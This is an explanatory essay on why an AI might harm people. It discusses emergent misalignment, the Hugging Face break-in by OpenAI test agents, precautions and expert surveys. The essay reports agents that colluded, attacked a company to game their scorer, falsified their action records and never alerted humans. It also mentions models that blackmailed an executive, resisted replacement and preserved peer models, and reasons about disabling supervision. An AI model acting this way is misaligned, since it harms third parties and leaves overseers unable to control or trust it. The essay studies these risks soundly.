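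A machine may therefore not need feelings to behave as an angry or desperate person would. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. The patterns also respond to other people's emotions. An "angry" pattern may be active because a user is describing a coworker who steals credit for the user's work, so it doesn't show that the model is angry on its own behalf.

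For the rebellion story, it matters most whether anything like anger lasts. The researchers found no persistent activity that stored an emotional state for the assistant. The activity patterns followed whatever passage the model was processing, although the model could look back at earlier parts of the conversation. A grudge might therefore last as long as the model could still look back at the insult. To carry it into other conversations, the model would need notes or further training.

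### Villains, bad code and stories about AI

If a user asks a chatbot to play a computer that hates humanity, it may well describe how it will exterminate us. This is weak evidence of motive, because a model would write the speech on request whether or not it wanted people dead. Sofroniew and colleagues treat even the helpful assistant as a character that the model writes, so a villain's speech is also weak evidence about the assistant.

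Hostility that nobody asked for is more informative. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. None of the examples were about AI or humanity. Afterward, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, or by giving dangerous advice. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned.

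The researchers then trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the users asked for flawed code to teach a security class. This model didn't become hostile, so the flaws alone didn't cause the hostility. The original examples showed an assistant harming people who trusted it, and the first model seems to have learned to play that sort of character in other situations too.

Nobody had wronged this model, and better treatment would not have prevented its answers, even though enslaving humans sounds like something from *R.U.R.* The model also only answered questions, which is very different from carrying out a plan. The experiment shows that a small amount of bad training can make a model hostile in general, which is a serious problem for developers regardless of its answers about humans.

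In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI shapes how models behave. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training that turned the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is better evidence that models imitate what they read than a model's resemblance to a film villain is.

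### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to help analyze about 1,300 records of the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

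OpenAI was running the agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. The agents found another way to work out the text, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out there how the scorer worked. In fact the scorer didn't read the records, so they could have passed by handing in the text.

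The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60, while roughly 30 others seemed mainly to want solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Most of the 100 also showed a broader interest in getting shared equipment or passwords, and 21 wanted to help the other agents.

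The task explanation fits best if the task means getting a passing score. The agents knew that OpenAI had not authorized the attack. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This motive is very different from wanting to hurt Hugging Face, although the difference did not reduce the harm to the company.

Self-protection is a poor explanation for the agents' behavior. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One of them hesitated to give up its large remaining budget for further work, but only because it would lose its chance of passing. Once it decided that this chance was close to zero anyway, it called the sacrifice rational. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because the experiment might spoil that agent's own result. Both seem to have valued staying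 in operation because it could help their scores.

The agents' loyalty to one another is harder to explain. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the human urge to protect others, and also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". The loyalty at Hugging Face may have a simpler explanation, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes rewarded working together.

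None of the seven kinds of reason that the investigators list is resentment or a wish to punish anyone, even though the agents had been given an impossible task. That is perhaps the nearest thing in this case to mistreatment, and a person who discovered that an employer had done the same might well feel cheated. The agents directed their effort at the scorer, which was the obstacle, rather than at the people who had set the task.

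These findings call for some caution. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents' reasons and didn't have time to check the classification in detail. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. On the other hand, the agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their thoughts, which makes the thoughts more believable. The 700 attackers were also unrepresentative of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started. Those that found the message board mostly had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat.

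GPT-5.6 Sol's role also shows how little one kind of test can predict the results of another. When Biyani and colleagues asked it to stop, it failed to stop in at most 0.3 percent of tests. A model can almost always stop when its operator tells it to and still break into a company when nobody tells it to stop.

The incident is poor evidence for the rebellion story, but it supports part of the displacement story. Hundreds of agents harmed a company they had nothing against because they thought it might help them reach a goal. Many also wanted passwords and equipment before they knew what they would use them for, as instrumental convergence predicts. Some agents recognized limits. One refused to take part, another avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines, and a third blocked a plan to email a stranger under false pretenses. But such scruples rarely stopped the attack, and no agent tried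 to alert a human.

### What would show an aim to eradicate humanity

Killing people in general would not have helped the system achieve its goal in any of these cases. The blackmailing models needed to stop one executive. The ExploitGym agents needed a scorer that would pass them, and without people nobody would have given them a score.

To find such an aim, researchers would have to offer a system a choice between killing and sparing people, and vary how much it would lose by each choice. For example, an agent controlling a simulated economy could be given two plans for completing its assignment, only one of which kills everyone.

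| The agent's attitude to human survival | Lethal plan works 1% better | Both work equally well | Lethal plan works 10% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants people dead | Kills | Kills | Kills, if it wants this enough |
| Indifferent | Kills | Could do either | Spares |
| Gives it a weight of 5% | Spares | Spares | Spares |

Killing people is a separate aim only for an agent that gives up some of its assignment to do it. An agent that kills for a 1 percent gain in its assignment would be just as dangerous to live with, and would be good evidence for the displacement story, but it would have no reason to kill anyone once the gain disappeared.

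To establish a motive, a test would have to show the agent making the same choice in many different settings, with plainly worded instructions and without anyone asking it to play a part. The agent would also have to believe that the people were real, which is hard to arrange because models often suspect they are being tested. Evidence from outside a laboratory would be stronger, for example if an agent with an ordinary job secretly spent its resources on a way to kill large numbers of people and returned to the project after an interruption.

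Investigators of such an incident would also need to find out where the aim came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behavior. The Hugging Face investigation covered neither question, so it doesn't show how far those agents would have gone.

Even a thorough search of today's systems could miss a machine that is indifferent to people but still depends on them. Such a machine could pass every test in which it has nothing to gain from harming people, and it might not have formed any plan for investigators to find. Evidence that present models don't want people dead is therefore much more reassuring about a rebellion than about what a far more capable and independent system might do.

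## Matching precautions to the danger

A precaution can change what a machine wants, limit what it can do, or keep people from building it. Each of the main proposals depends on an assumption about the machine's motive, though its supporters don't always state it.

| Precaution | Story it answers | What it assumes about motive | How it fails if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in obedience | Rebellion and pre-emption | No goal of the machine's own outweighs an order | A machine with such a goal obeys only while it has to; a bad owner gets a perfect weapon |
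| Decent treatment | Rebellion | The machine minds how people treat it | An indifferent machine carries on as before |
| Training machines to care about people | Displacement | Training can produce a lasting concern for the right things | A powerful machine protects something people didn't mean |
| Machines without goals of their own | Displacement | A system that only predicts has no use for power | People attach it to a goal |
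| Slowing or stopping development | Displacement | Nobody can yet make a machine's motives reliable | People lose benefits for nothing, or a less careful developer takes the lead |

### Asimov's laws and the obedient machine

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and he invented the best-known safeguard against it. His Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in full in the story "Runaround" (1942):

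1. A robot must not hurt people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people, unless this would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this would break either of the other two.

Asimov's laws of robotics rank a robot's own survival last, so a robot that follows them has no reason to fight whoever switches it off. The laws therefore deal with pre-emptive attacks as well as rebellion.

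Asimov got many of his plots from the ways the laws could go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually tell a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous. The manufacturer gave this expensive model an unusually strong Third Law, so the weak order and the strong self-protection cancel out. The robot circles the pool for hours while the men, who need the selenium to survive the heat, wait. In the novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective realizes that the First Law covers only harm that a robot knows about. One robot can poison a drink and another can serve it without either knowing it is taking part in a murder. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that run the world economy disempower humanity while following the First Law. They conclude that they can best protect humanity by staying in charge, and they quietly push their opponents aside.

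Developers can train a language model to follow such laws, but a machine with its own goal might obey them only while people could punish it.

Perfect obedience would not protect people from a dangerous owner. Suppose a government has police machines that carry out any order from headquarters. They have no resentments or desires and stop as soon as headquarters tells them to, so they pass every test for a rebellious or power-seeking motive. If headquarters ordered them to fire on a crowd of protesters, they would all fire, whereas some human officers might refuse.

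Requiring two commanders to approve such an order would help. If one commander in a thousand would approve it, two chosen independently would both approve it only once in a million cases. But a ruler who wants the order carried out will appoint two commanders who approve it. The other remedy is a machine that refuses some orders, as Asimov's robots do under the First Law. People's safety then depends on the machine's judgment about which orders are wrong, rather than on its obedience.

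### Decent treatment

Anthropic doesn't know whether its AI models have interests, but it has adopted several *model-welfare* measures to protect them in case they do. In August 2025, it let two of its models end conversations with users who persistently abused them. That November, it promised to keep the weights of retired models, and to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. It also cited safety, because some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

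Such measures make sense if a machine can hold a grievance. They might even help with a language model that only imitates one, because a model that nobody insults receives less text that prompts an angry reply. They do not protect people from a machine that is indifferent to them.

Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse, and its only goal is to ship as many parcels as possible. It expects to ship 100 million this year under human supervision and 105 million without it. If it tries to disable the supervision, there is a 2 percent chance that the staff will notice and switch it off before it ships anything. It tries anyway, because it would still ship 102.9 million parcels on average.

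Now suppose the system's managers treat it better: they thank it, let it break off abusive conversations and give it an hour's rest every day. The thanks don't change the number of parcels. The daily rest cuts its supervised total to about 96 million, which makes getting rid of the supervisors more attractive. The chance of getting caught needed to deter the system therefore rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

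Better monitoring works on a machine that is indifferent to humans, but kindness does not. The reverse could easily be true of a vengeful machine. Unlike kindness, rights and bargains can offer even an indifferent machine something that serves its goal.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI systems "maternal instincts". As the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh describes the proposal in Arab News, such a system would value human well-being the way a mother values her child, even though the child is far less capable. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors a related method in which developers train models on a "constitution", a set of values and principles that the model uses during every training task.

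Both ideas address the central problem in the displacement story, but they require training to produce concern for the right things. Motherhood is an awkward model for that concern. A mother overrules her baby, deciding when it sleeps and taking sharp objects away from it, which is reasonable because the baby can't judge for itself and will grow up. Human judgment might never catch up with a superintelligence's. Mothers also favor their own children, so a machine that felt this way about one country's citizens might treat everyone else badly.

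In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even a kind superintelligence would be a disaster. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A kind superintelligence would still dominate us, as kind owners dominate their pets. Sparrow doubts that designers could make a superintelligence unable ever to want to harm us, and he adds that fixed motives would make things worse if its idea of our interests turned out to differ from ours.

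Sparrow's argument doesn't rule out maternal instincts as a precaution against extinction, since most people would rather be a superintelligence's pets than be dead. But it is a strong objection to relying on them to prevent disempowerment. Such instincts might also fail to stop a gradual displacement if companies whose systems cared less about people made more money.

Rafizadeh suspects that intelligence might bring kindness with it. The most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and he wonders whether a far greater intelligence would find cruelty and domination self-defeating. He admits that nobody knows. The people he has met all inherited human sympathy, so they are weak evidence of how an intelligence without it would behave.

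### Machines that predict but don't act

The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worries most about systems that act rather than just answer questions, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would only answer questions. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data and estimate how likely each is. The other would answer questions by weighing what the theories predict. A system that only makes predictions would gain nothing from staying on, unlike the coffee robot.

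Scientist AI could also guard other systems. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were 1 in 100,000, and agents took 10 million actions a day that each carried half that risk, the guard would allow all of them, and about 50 a day would cause serious harm.

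The design assumes that people will leave the predictor as it is. A company could ask it which message would earn the most money, send that message, report the result back and ask again. The combined system would pursue money much as an agent would, even though none of its parts had that goal. A guard that judges actions one at a time might also miss gradual displacement. When freight company B stopped having managers approve its plans, that decision would probably have looked harmless on its own.

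### Amodei's slowdown

People who think that nobody can yet make a machine's motives reliable often want to slow down. Amodei joined them in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in this order:

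1. Outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's argument depends only on agents being misaligned and more capable. It would be just as strong if they felt nothing, although his phrase for the Hugging Face agents, a "fanatically devoted collective", sounds like a rebellion.

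He doesn't want to stop AI development, but he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment goes wrong. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

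The plan depends on what outsiders are allowed to see and publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes an early trial, in which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered useful to competitors, so almost nobody else can check the conclusion.

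### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole world to stop developing superhuman AI. They argue in their 2025 book that present methods can't give a superhuman system goals that remain safe. If they are right, Amodei's extra year would help only if someone used it to find very different methods. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb data centers that broke an agreed limit on computing power. Such strikes would be much narrower than Butler's war on every machine, but they would still risk a war between countries.

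Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set an example of safety, and that this pushes its rivals to race too. Sparrow's point about freedom is a separate reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on correctly diagnosing the machine's motives.

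Governments have shown little interest even in Amodei's milder plan. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and Beijing dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own.

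If the danger is remote, stopping mainly means losing the good that AI would have done in the meantime. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay led to 10 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. A delay that merely gave the lead to a less careful developer might increase that chance.

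### What surveys have asked

Reports that AI researchers see a 5 or 10 percent chance of human extinction usually rely on surveys that the group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The main survey question is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who sees a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 8 percent chance of disempowerment would therefore give the same answer as someone who puts all 10 percent on extinction.

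AI Impacts asked researchers the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 figures as 5 and 16.2 percent. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading companies. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026.

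The same researchers did not agree on a remedy. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems, while *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half would slow or stop. Support for a slowdown appears to have grown, but the Cybernews sample was small and the two surveys asked different questions.

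In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about destruction and loss of control separately, in a poll for Yahoo News reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Fifty-three percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent that it would become too advanced for humans to control. "Somewhat likely" could mean 20 percent to one person and 60 to another, so these results can't be compared directly with the researchers' probabilities.

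Other surveys did not ask specifically about extinction or disempowerment. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused "catastrophe" at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8 percent of the experts picked.

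None of the reported questions asked why a machine would harm people. The closest was AI Impacts' question about how much concern various scenarios deserved. Forty-six percent of the researchers thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for AI that makes it easier to spread false information. Badly set goals are part of the displacement scenario, but a researcher who was concerned about them might still have been picturing a rebellion like Skynet's.

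### What individuals have said

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Many reports pair this claim with a figure of more than 10 percent, which comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and not from Coxon. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) credits the figure to the company in its summary. But Hubinger gave it as his own view, writing "I personally think", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

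*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* collect several other estimates.

| Person | Chance that AI kills everyone | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | No figure, only that it "could" | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
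| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Williams's figure assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of either, his overall estimate could be anywhere from 35 to 70 percent, depending on how much he expected those measures to help. Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Coxon and Hubinger both say they fear systems that improve themselves beyond human control, not current models. Their warnings are therefore about displacement, and Coxon's suggested remedy, a temporary ban on making models more capable, fits that concern.

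Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, which Palisade Research published. Palisade says the group isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and many of them work on safety. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspects some of the recent alarm could be marketing, because Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. That might explain why a company tolerates such statements, but it is a weaker explanation for why someone who resigns would make them.

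### What doubters would do instead

People who think the danger is remote or overstated rarely recommend doing nothing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, and who want research and regulation to address discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Many researchers share these priorities. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* likewise concludes from thousands of written answers that researchers' worries are more varied and immediate than extinction. A researcher who names something else as the main concern may still think that extinction has a 5 percent chance.

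The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary methods of control to work. They would audit and monitor systems and give each one only the access its job requires. They would also strengthen society's defenses, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the restriction failed.

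LeCun, who dismisses the idea that machines will want to dominate us, would design systems that can pursue only the goals people give them, within built-in limits that include submission to humans and empathy. This approach resembles Asimov's laws and, like them, offers weak protection when the danger comes from the people giving the orders.

Some of the doubters' measures would be useful even if the doubters are wrong. An agent that can't reach a company's passwords can't misuse them, whether it is angry, indifferent or following a criminal's orders. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would fail against a machine that could get around every limit people set, but they doubt that anyone will build one soon.
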